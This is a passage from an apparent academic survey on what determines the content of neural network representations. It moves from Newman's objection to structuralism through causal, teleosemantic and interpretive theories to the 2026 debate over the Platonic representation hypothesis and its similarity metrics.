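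Lewis accepted something close to this. As van Fraassen (1997) describes the position in *Putnam's Paradox*, classes are real and divide into arbitrary and natural ones. Lewis thought that most are arbitrary and only a few follow real divisions in nature. A word can then refer only to something reasonably natural, which rules out cat*. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar move in 1928 by requiring relations that people can experience, as Isaac (2019) recounts in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*. Isaac adds that Russell wrote to Newman that same year to concede the point, and proposed a relation that people can perceive directly, co-punctuality (roughly, overlap in space and time). *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) disputes how much Russell conceded, arguing that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

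Philosophers have raised several difficulties for natural relations. Kleiner mentions that the list of natural kinds may change as science progresses, and that telling natural kinds from others may require nonstructural knowledge. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, who rejected a restriction on relations, proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory's language. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution in effect needs the restriction after all. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of structuralism. The complaint is fair against anyone who holds, like Russell, that we know only structure, but it needn't concern an interpretability researcher, who can also look at the inputs.

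A further limitation of naturalness, and one that matters more for networks, is that it excludes bizarre contents but not ordinary rivals. If a row of evenly spaced activations represents an ordered quantity, that quantity might be temperature, weight or time, all of which are natural. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) accept this point, though they think that language models do represent the world. They write that several networks of physical properties could stand in the same relations, leaving open which one a state refers to, and they suggest combining structure with other conditions.

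Another reply is that Newman's objection depends on how one describes structural knowledge. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, a theory keeps none of its own terms and asserts only that some things and relations fit it. We then know only how many things there are, as Newman said. On the second, we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, so we know how the relations are arranged among the objects but not which object is which. This knowledge is far from trivial. According to Lutz, Newman's objection on this reading simply expresses what structural realists believe.

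Isaac defends a similar position with an example from mathematics. We can pair the counting numbers one to one with the positive fractions, then define a new order on the fractions that copies 1, 2, 3 and so on. This does not show that the fractions are ordered like the counting numbers, because "ordered" already meant ordered by size, and in that order there is always another fraction between any two. Asking whether two structures match makes sense only once we have said which relations we are comparing.

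According to Isaac, we don't need to know all the relevant features of the world beforehand. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s, they knew the eye's wiring carried the visual scene to these cells, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells were responding to moving edges at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't have stipulated this result, because the cells could respond only to features that reached them through the eye.

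Isaac therefore accepts a claim of matching structure only if there is some reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. This is a good rule, but it relies heavily on facts about causes. Hubel and Wiesel found out what the cells responded to by changing the picture on the screen, and they could not have learned this from the pattern of firing alone.

### Proposals from consciousness science

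Researchers who describe experiences as points in a space face Newman's problem. Kleiner argues that they usually count such a space as the structure of experience if its points are properties of experience and the required relation among them exists. By Newman's argument, that relation always exists if there are enough points. With people, researchers can avoid this problem by pointing to the experience they mean, but Kleiner thinks this fails for animals and language models, which don't share our use of words. Integrated information theory, a prominent theory of experience, calculates a mathematical structure for any system and identifies it with the system's experience. It doesn't specify which parts of the structure correspond to which features of the experience, so on the usual understanding its claim would convey nothing beyond the number of elements.

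Lyre, following Russell, answers that the sense organs carry certain relations in space and time over into the brain. For instance, two successive flashes cause successive changes in the nerves. Artificial networks can preserve a few such relations. A language model receives words in order, and an image classifier receives neighbouring parts of a picture in neighbouring places. But two activations are "close together" when their lists of numbers are similar, regardless of where the computer stores them or when they occur. Lyre's answer therefore gives little support to the similarity tables on which structuralists about networks rely.

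Kleiner's own solution is to require that a relation not only exist but also correspond to a real feature of experience. The experienced similarity of two shades of red might be such a feature. The feature must remain whenever the experience changes in a way that preserves the relation, and disappear whenever the change doesn't preserve it. An arbitrary relation such as S would normally have no corresponding feature.

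If a relation is so irregular that every item has a unique place in it, its only symmetry is the one that moves nothing, and Kleiner proves that no feature of experience can meet the requirement for such a relation. Kleiner suggests that it isn't a proper object of structural claims, because variations can't probe it. But unpaired alignment succeeds only when the structure is irregular in this way. In the second table of photographs, the relation "this pair is more alike than that pair" gives each of the four items a unique place, so Kleiner's requirement would exclude it. One could avoid this by treating each degree of similarity as a separate relation, since the cat and the dog can still swap places without changing the relation "similar to degree 0.8". But the verdict would then depend on how one writes down the same six numbers, which is uncomfortable.

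A version of Kleiner's requirement could still be useful for networks. A researcher can make two activations less similar and check whether anything later in the network changes accordingly. This would help separate similarities that the network uses from those that only the researcher has calculated. But the first of Kleiner's two conditions assumes that the points are already properties of experience. The corresponding assumption for a network would be that its states already have contents, which is what a structuralist wants to explain.

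### What measurement settles

A researcher who compares activations computes a particular relation, such as a dot product or a distance, rather than merely asserting that some relation exists. The result could have been different, because the fact that there are four photographs doesn't determine whether the cat's activation is closer to the dog's or to the truck's. Newman allowed for this from the start, writing that the important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation". Lutz's second reading therefore applies to networks almost unchanged. A similarity table gives real knowledge of how a known relation is arranged, though not of which item is which. Isaac's demand that one specify the relation beforehand also applies, and researchers meet it whenever they choose a measure.

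But this answers Newman's objection only on the network's side. A structuralist also says that the states are about whatever things in the world have the matching structure. If any relation between things may count, we can make one up under which the teaspoon, the Moon, the stamp and the lake match the table as well as the animals and vehicles do. The structuralist therefore has to say which relation in the world should match closeness in the network. It could be visual similarity, for example, or similarity in price.

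Once someone has matched closeness in this layer to visual likeness, the items may not need labels. If the candidates are a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and their visual likenesses are as irregular as the second table, only one assignment fits. An anchor can therefore attach to a relation instead of an item, and one anchor to a relation may replace many anchors to items. It is still an anchor, because the table doesn't show why closeness should correspond to visual likeness rather than, say, similarity in price. An explanation would presumably mention the network's inputs or what its training rewarded.

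### Colour words in a rotated space

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether language models trained only on text could connect words to simple non-linguistic worlds after seeing a handful of examples as anchors. They compared small GPT-2 models, which had around 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These models are long out of date, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

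In one test, the model saw grids of zeros containing a single 1 and had to name the direction in which the 1 lay. The prompt could give examples for only north and east, then ask about south and west. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that GPT-3 could do this and also handled grids of new sizes. In another test, the model had to match colour names with RGB codes, which describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. One version gave the primary and secondary colours and some shades of red as examples, then tested colours including navy blue, which lies in a different region of the colour space. Patel and Pavlick found that the small models generalised poorly and often produced random words, as if they had not identified the task as one about colours. GPT-3 could learn the mappings, and many of its wrong answers were reasonable substitutes for the right one.

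A model might pass by remembering web pages that list colour names beside their codes, so Patel and Pavlick also tested worlds in which the usual pairings no longer held. In one, they rotated the whole colour space by 90 degrees. A quarter turn about the blue axis, for example, gives the name "red" to the code that normally displays yellow, "yellow" to the code for green, "green" to the code for black, and "black" to the code for red. This moves every name but keeps the distances between the named colours the same. In another world, they reassigned the colours at random, which does not preserve those distances. Remembering the usual codes doesn't help in either world, but knowing how colours are related can help in the rotated one. The direction test also used rotated grids, and GPT-3 generalised from the examples there too.

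Success under rotation is good evidence that a model knows relations among the words and can use them to extend a mapping. The geometry explains why a few examples may be enough. In three dimensions, exact distances to four points that don't all lie in one plane fix the position of every other point. Four suitable colours could therefore determine where navy blue belongs. (Shades of red alone would be a poor choice, because they lie close together and a small error in the distances would become a large one on the far side of the space.)

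The same success counts against the view that these relations determine what the words refer to. The ordinary space and the rotated one fit the distances equally well, so the distances alone give no basis for choosing between them. The examples in the prompt settled which one applied. Human judgements of colour similarity are less regular than a cube of colour codes, so they may allow fewer such rearrangements, but that is due to human colour vision and doesn't hold for structures in general.

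GPT-3's success in the rotated world also doesn't show that the content of "red" changed. Someone who agrees to call yellow things "red" during a game keeps the ordinary concept of red and follows a temporary rule about the word. GPT-3 may have done something similar. We can't tell from its answers whether it did this or whether what the word represented really changed. The grids and codes were also only text in the prompt.

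## The case that causes, use or an interpreter fix the concept

If the relations among a network's states don't determine what those states represent, something else may. Philosophers have looked mainly to causes (where a word or state comes from), to use (what a state does for the system that has it) and to interpreters (what someone can predict by describing the system as representing things). Most of them accept that structure matters but, unlike structuralists, deny that a researcher who had only the complete structure would know what any of it was about.

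### Words with histories

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to depends more on its history than on what speakers believe. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same conclusions from "this is water" and connected the word with thirst, rain and fish in the same way. Yet "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using the word for. A complete map of the concept's relations to other concepts would be the same on both planets, so if Putnam is right, it doesn't determine what the word refers to.

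Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They compare two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants crawling through sand trace out the first by chance. Luke, a logic student, sends the second in a text message after reading a one-sentence article that wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. The ants' pattern doesn't mean anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, so having the right information can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke's use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano.

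Suppose that a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. One could object, as with Bender and Koller's octopus, that the model has received only text. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the text came from people who used its words to refer to things. Reference doesn't require knowledge of this history, for the model or for Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to converse on it. Most people would presumably agree that when Izzy writes "Peano", the name refers to Peano.

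They leave open whether models' words refer, because a speaker may have to belong to a speech community, and perhaps also have a minimal intention, like a small child's, to use words as others do. They don't settle whether language models meet these conditions.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replied in the same journal that a word's history doesn't by itself explain its reference. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O has to show why it doesn't refer to something else. History is enough to rule out XYZ, since there was none on Earth when people began using the word. But it doesn't rule out oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen, so every causal chain from the word back to water also leads back to oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who wouldn't apply the word to pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for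 glasses of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with how sensitive the experiment is to isotopes. Someone has to pick out the uses that matter, and that seems to take the kind of beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to avoid relying on.

This objection counts against the view that history alone fixes a concept, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. People do somehow mean water and not oxygen when they say "water", and a model that learns from their text might inherit that meaning without having to establish it again. Kripke's own account makes inheritance harder, because it requires each speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag doubts that language models have such intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report several replies.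 One is that designers built these models to continue existing patterns of use, which may be enough to replace an intention. Another is that repetition alone can pass reference on. Neither reply obviously helps when a model makes up a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has made from typed characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit from.

On the causal view, what a model's words refer to depends on where the training text came from and how people used the words in it, and hardly at all on the model's activations. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano because of the name's history, it does so whatever internal state produced it, even a state that the model also uses for Gödel. Interpretability researchers study internal states, so they also need a causal theory of what those states are about. The simplest is that a state is about whatever causes it.

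### Dogs and badly lit horses

Fodor raised the disjunction problem against causal theories of content. Suppose that a direction in an image classifier is strongly active for photographs of dogs, and also for a few photographs of horses in bad light. If a state is about whatever causes it, this activation is about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, because both cause it. The response to the horses is then correct, and no response could ever count as a mistake. This rules out the natural interpretation, that the direction means "dog" and the network gets the horses wrong.

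It is also unclear which cause in the chain the direction represents. The dog causes the activation, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern of pixels in the photograph. More photographs of the same kind don't resolve either difficulty, because they give a fuller list of what triggers the direction without showing which triggers are errors.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the problem to argue against inferring shared content from similar structure. They target the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which large networks come to resemble each other because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing, across networks, the similarities among activations for the same inputs. Two classifiers could have identical similarity tables and both place the badly lit horses among the dogs. Both might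 represent dogs and make the same mistakes, or both might represent something cruder, such as four-legged things with a certain outline, and make no mistakes. The tables would be the same either way. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence may show only that training on a lot of data leads networks to sort it in similar ways, because those ways are useful.

Their argument doesn't affect a weaker version of the hypothesis that they also mention, in which models converge on one statistical description of whatever generates their data. But the argument does apply well beyond similarity tables. For example, a researcher who trains a probe to find "dog" in the activations can count the probe's errors only because someone has labelled the photographs. Those labels record what is in the photographs, which may differ from what the network represents as being in them.

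*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue written for interpretability researchers, describes the practical consequences of this. A researcher who looks for a direction that is active if and only if there is a horse may overlook the real horse direction, because the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse. Or the researcher may find the direction but conclude that it stands for several unrelated things, when it stands only for horses and is sometimes active in error. A comment on the dialogue adds that the measuring tool may be at fault. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts, and an extracted "cat" feature might respond to raccoons even though the classifier's own cat detector does not. The same record of activations could therefore reflect a direction that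 stands for several things, a mistake by the network or a defect in the tool.

### What a state is for

The simple causal theory doesn't distinguish what a state responds to from what it is supposed to respond to. Teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, draws this distinction by explaining content with a notion of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, since it helped their ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping malfunctions. Similarly, a state represents dogs, roughly, if its past responses to dogs explain why evolution or learning preserved it. On this view, misrepresentation is a malfunction, which occurs when a horse triggers the state that represents dogs.

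For a neural network, the relevant history is mostly its training. Suppose the training set contained pictures of badly lit horses labelled "horse". Whenever the network classified one as a dog, the training procedure adjusted the weights to make that answer less likely. The direction survived because it responded to dogs, even though it also responded to those horses. If a careless labeller had marked the horses as dogs, responding to them would have helped preserve the direction, and it would be hard to call that response an error. A researcher who accepts teleosemantics therefore has to examine the training data and what the training rewarded, as well as the finished network.

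In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original but has no evolutionary past. Millikan's theory makes the content of thoughts depend on that kind of history, so it has the strange consequence that none of Swampman's thoughts are about anything.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea softens this result by letting recent history count. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, a commentary on the book in which Shea (2018) sets out the theory, gives the definitions. An outcome is a task function of a system if two conditions hold:

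- the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions;
- either a designer intended the system to produce it, or some process has stabilised it, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive.

An internal state represents something if it correlates with that thing or corresponds to it structurally, and if the system uses this relation in processing the state to perform a task function. Swampman has no representations at first but acquires them by interacting with its surroundings, and a network can acquire them through training.

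Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept the corresponding verdict about language models. On their view, if random initialisation produced exactly the weights of a fully trained model, the new model's states would represent nothing, although even brief further training would begin to give them content. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to theories on which fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) can determine whether a model's words refer. If a model were already so good that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, such theories could imply that its words refer but those of an identical model that skipped fine-tuning do not. Søgaard prefers a mixed view on which a model's internal structure naturally fixes some concepts, such as colours, and chains of communication fix others, such as proper names.

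Søgaard also worries that copies of one model could differ in content because of how people copied them. That seems less troubling, since a copy's weights still come from the original's training. But anyone who thinks this history matters to content has to accept that networks with identical weights can differ in content. In that case, measuring activations could not settle what the states are about without a record of where the weights came from.

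Even a complete record might not settle what a state represents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its surroundings are nearly always flies and nearly always food. The state that triggers the snapping could therefore represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Shea chooses food, or more exactly nutritious flying objects, because citing food explains the frog's success in fewer steps. If we cite small dark things instead, we also have to say that such things are usually nutritious. Egan objects that all three correlations are equally real and that the preference for fewer steps is ours. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, studied the toad's visual system and concluded that the corresponding state represents a moving wormlike stimulus, because that best describes what activates the relevant cells.

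The same choice arises for a classifier if dogs were the only fluffy things in its training photographs. Responding to fluffiness and responding to dogs would have earned the same reward. Shea's approach seems to imply that the direction represents dogs, because that directly explains why the answer "dog" was correct, so responding to a woolly rug is an error. Neander's approach, applied to the same training history, seems to imply that the direction represents fluffiness, so its response to the rug is correct.

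Comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raise two more difficulties. First, if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse. Past selection therefore can't settle whether the brain has a broken horse detector or a working detector of horses and cows at night. One comment suggests looking at future selection instead, and counting a response as an error if later feedback would remove it. This could work for a network that is still learning, but not for one whose weights are fixed. Second, training rewards the output of the whole network, so it may put no pressure on any single component to detect one kind of thing.

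### Correspondences that the network uses

Part of structuralism may also be defensible if it appeals to function. Newman showed that matching structures are easy to find. Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match gives a structure content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at some task.

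The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and they could perhaps be paired with things in the world so that the colour differences mirror a relation among those things. But nothing in the brain reacts to a neuron's colour, so the colours represent nothing. Success must also depend on how well the internal relation matches the relation outside. Distances between the states of a frog's brain might, by luck, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain uses those distances, the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches flies. The same condition excludes Newman-style matches with teaspoons and lakes.

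A similarity table doesn't show whether either condition holds. For language models, Iwan Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. In the models they studied, certain layers added a particular vector to the activation for "Poland", after which the model answered "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activation for "China", the answer became "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is probably more complicated. The result also concerns the difference between two activations, whereas similarity tables usually record distances, and it remains open whether later layers respond to distances in general.

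It is harder to show what the success depends on. A model's states for countries and capitals may match the real relation between the two, but they may also match how people write about them. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people usually write next. Whether it has failed depends on its task, which Williams, following Shea, identifies by looking at how the model was trained. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, rewards a language model for predicting the next word of existing text, so "Warsaw" would count as a success. Many models are then fine-tuned on human ratings, and raters may mark answers down for being false, so "Warsaw" could count as a failure for such a model.

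We can't tell from the task alone which correspondence a model uses, because it might predict text by representing the real capitals. Williams therefore proposes adjusting the activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them to match the statistics of text more closely, and comparing how much each change improves performance. This test only works where the real capitals and the text statistics differ, as they may for Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

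In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test with the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's activation for a city away from the one its true coordinates implied, the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing a match with text statistics. They also scored the answers by truth, although the models had only been pre-trained and should perhaps have been scored by how probable their answers were.

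The requirement that a system "exploit" structure may also be too weak to separate structural representation from simple detection. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. The cell's on and off states match the presence and absence of ultrasound, and this match helps the cricket escape. The cell is therefore a structural representation by a loose definition, though it is hardly more map-like than a thermostat. Artiga considers a stricter definition, on which the system must use the relation between its states to deal with the relation between the things they stand for, as a traveller does when reading the distance from Paris to Berlin off a map. To show that a network meets this definition, a researcher would need evidence that later layers use the relation between two activations, not just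 each activation separately.

### Two routes from text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the general difficulty for language models the vector grounding problem. A model manipulates lists of numbers only according to their numerical values, and the problem is to explain how these lists can refer to things in the world without relying on human interpreters. It descends from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad illustrated in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

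Coelho Mollo and Millière think that giving a model a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect its representations to the world. CLIP, an image model, learned to match photographs with their captions. This connects its representations of pictures with its representations of text, but leaves open what connects either to the world. Learning how words relate to other words leaves the same question open, except perhaps for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

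They propose that a state must carry information about something in the world and have the function of carrying it. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Text carries information about the world because people who deal with the world wrote it, and most people who talk about enriched uranium have also only heard or read about it. The function has to come from training, and they describe two ways it might.

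The first is fine-tuning on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and the procedure then makes the preferred answers more probable. This selects internal states because they help the model produce answers that fit the facts. Any mistakes the model still makes can now count as misrepresentation, because its states have a standard they can fail to meet. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that pre-training accounts for most of what these models can do, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states mean anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is, since simple animals also have meaningful states.

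That answer seems right, but the route has another weakness, which is that judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they share a false belief, the procedure favours answers that agree with it. The states that survive training might have the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what judges will accept, and these differ exactly when the judges are wrong. The same problem arises with the frog, whose state might have the function of tracking flies or of tracking small dark things.

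The second route, which Coelho Mollo and Millière defend more cautiously, needs only pre-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Researchers found directions in its activations for whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they edited these activations to change a square's owner, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

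This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, but weaker evidence that the representation is connected to anything beyond text, because the list of moves completely determines the position. Facts about the world, such as Poland's current capital, can't be worked out from the rules of a game in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to give internal states world-involving functions only in limited domains.

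Millière and Buckner use grammar to illustrate the evidence that a functional theory requires. Suppose a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe should be able to read this from the activations, and removing the information should disrupt the model's choice of verb. Those two tests don't show that the state can be mistaken, so the researcher also looks at sentences with a singular subject where the model wrongly chooses a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" in those cases, and changing only that part of the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner note that this test needs a prior theory of what the state is supposed to be about. Such a theory is easy to supply for English grammar, but the standard for a state that someone calls "fairness" would be much less clear.

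### Content as a way of predicting

Someone playing against a chess program can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, without knowing anything about its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed this idea from the early 1970s, called it taking the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if describing it this way reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them. He thought the patterns that make the predictions succeed are real, so he didn't regard beliefs as mere fictions.

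As Millière and Buckner report, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take a similar approach to the names that language models make up. They suggest that a model has certain intentions if attributing them to it is the most tractable way to explain what it does. The model could then intend a new name to refer to something, which would give the name a reference without any earlier use.

The evidence for such a claim is behaviour, especially in situations the interpreter hasn't seen before. Behaviour is useful for describing a whole system, but we can learn little about the system's parts from it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in an enormous table of every possible exchange. One could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but no state inside it would function as a belief. The claim that a certain direction in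 a neural network represents dogs is about a part of the network, and successful predictions about the whole system don't show which part is responsible.

Egan applies a related idea to internal states. When cognitive scientists say that a cell in the visual system represents an edge, Egan takes this as shorthand for the fact that, in normal conditions, the cell's activity reliably correlates with the edges of objects. The cell, its activity and the correlation are real, and they explain how the animal copes. The content is a gloss (an informal commentary) that theorists add to help them keep track of the explanation. Several glosses may fit the same facts, as with the frog, so theorists choose the one that suits their purposes. Shea replies that anyone who accepts that these correlations explain success and failure has already accepted everything he means by content, so they disagree only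 about a word. Egan rejects this because she thinks the explanation is complete without any mention of content.

The two views would recommend the same experiments for much of interpretability. One comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* in effect adopts Egan's reading. It treats the claim that a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge as shorthand for predictions about what will happen if researchers remove the feature and ask a question whose answer is the bridge, or amplify it and ask about something else. A researcher who takes this view should write down what they would predict from a proposed label, and from its rivals, for inputs and changes that nobody has tried. For example, the labels "dog" and "fluffy thing" lead to different predictions about a hairless dog and a woolly rug.

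Misrepresentation is harder to accommodate, because interpreting the network as mistaken and interpreting it as accurate may predict the same activations. Another comment suggests looking at the predictions that follow from the state. If an observer's "horse" neuron responds to a cow at night and the observer then confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse, the observer is wrong. If the observer instead expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of the neuron. Error then depends on the system's own expectations instead of its past. This approach suits a language model, which keeps predicting what comes next, better than a classifier that only outputs a label.

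If the direction in such a classifier responds to the woolly rug and not to the hairless dog, "fluffy thing" is the better label for predicting its activity. But an engineer who wants to know when the classifier will fail may prefer to call the direction a dog detector, because then its response to the rug counts as an error. On Egan's view, both descriptions could be legitimate, and no further experiment on the network would show that either was wrong.

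## Whether networks share one relational structure

Structuralists hold that a state's place in a relational structure fixes its content. On this view, two networks can both represent dogs only if their structures are similar enough for a place in one to correspond to a place in the other. Structuralists therefore need separately trained networks to arrive at much the same structure. In 2026, several groups reanalysed the same 1,024 captioned pictures and reached different conclusions about whether this happens.

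### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, so a network that models photographs well and one that models text well should both learn about the events behind them. They expect the convergence to increase with scale, because fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one.

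They compare networks by their tables of dot products, as in RSA, but score the comparison by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then divide the number of inputs the two lists share by k. The score is the average over all inputs. In the second table of four photographs, with k = 1, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the truck. Any network with the same pairs gets a perfect score of 1, whatever its other similarities.

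Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks had more similar neighbours. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though many of the vision models had never been trained on text and the language models had never been trained on pictures.

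But the agreement was small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give a score of 0.135 for one such pair with k = 10, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The two models therefore shared, on average, one or two of each item's ten neighbours. They also note that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. Huh and colleagues say that convergence may be limited because different senses may capture different information, as touch conveys shape but not colour.

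Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't settle what their shared structure is about, as Landau and Keren argue. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a semantic structure but objects that representations can't converge on the events behind the data, because those events are not themselves a representation. A structuralist could do without the claim that representations converge on these events, since a shared structure would be enough.

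### How much agreement arises by chance

Two unrelated networks can have a high CKA score. Suppose both produce random activations for n inputs, with d₁ neurons in one and d₂ in the other. Each neuron in one network will be slightly correlated by chance with each neuron in the other. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that with standardised neurons the expected sum is d₁d₂/(n − 1), and that the chance level of CKA grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Larger models usually have more neurons per layer, so they can look more alike just because they are wider. The chance level of overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

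Deeper models are also more likely to get a high similarity score by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, as in the significance test for RSA, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score s is above c, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), and otherwise it is 0.

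They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They also found that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

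Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration method may have made the global trend disappear. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in those whose activations vary along many directions. The threshold for the best match therefore tends to come from these layers, while the real best match may come from others. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35, their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model appears to agree less.

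Calibration reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, a family of language models, where the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real scores grew faster than the thresholds, calibration only lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested. The LLaMA-1 correlations are based on only three model sizes, so their exact values mean little, but the reversal does reopen the question of global convergence.

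Shi and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when extreme activation values were clipped but fell when they were not. Huh and colleagues had clipped these values before comparing activations. The growth of neighbour overlap, which is part of both hypotheses, may therefore be less certain than it seems.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

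Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap looks only at nearby items and ignores the sizes of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the two measures can't show which of these differences matters. The paper therefore uses the minimum spanning tree, which covers the whole set of items but still ignores the sizes of the distances. The tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total distance. For the second table of photographs, it links the cat to the dog, the car to the truck, and the dog to the truck.

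After calibration, larger models agreed more about the links in the tree, as they did about neighbours. You et al. made the test stricter by giving a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. The weight is exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39 of a full match when τ = 0.1 and almost nothing when τ = 0.01.

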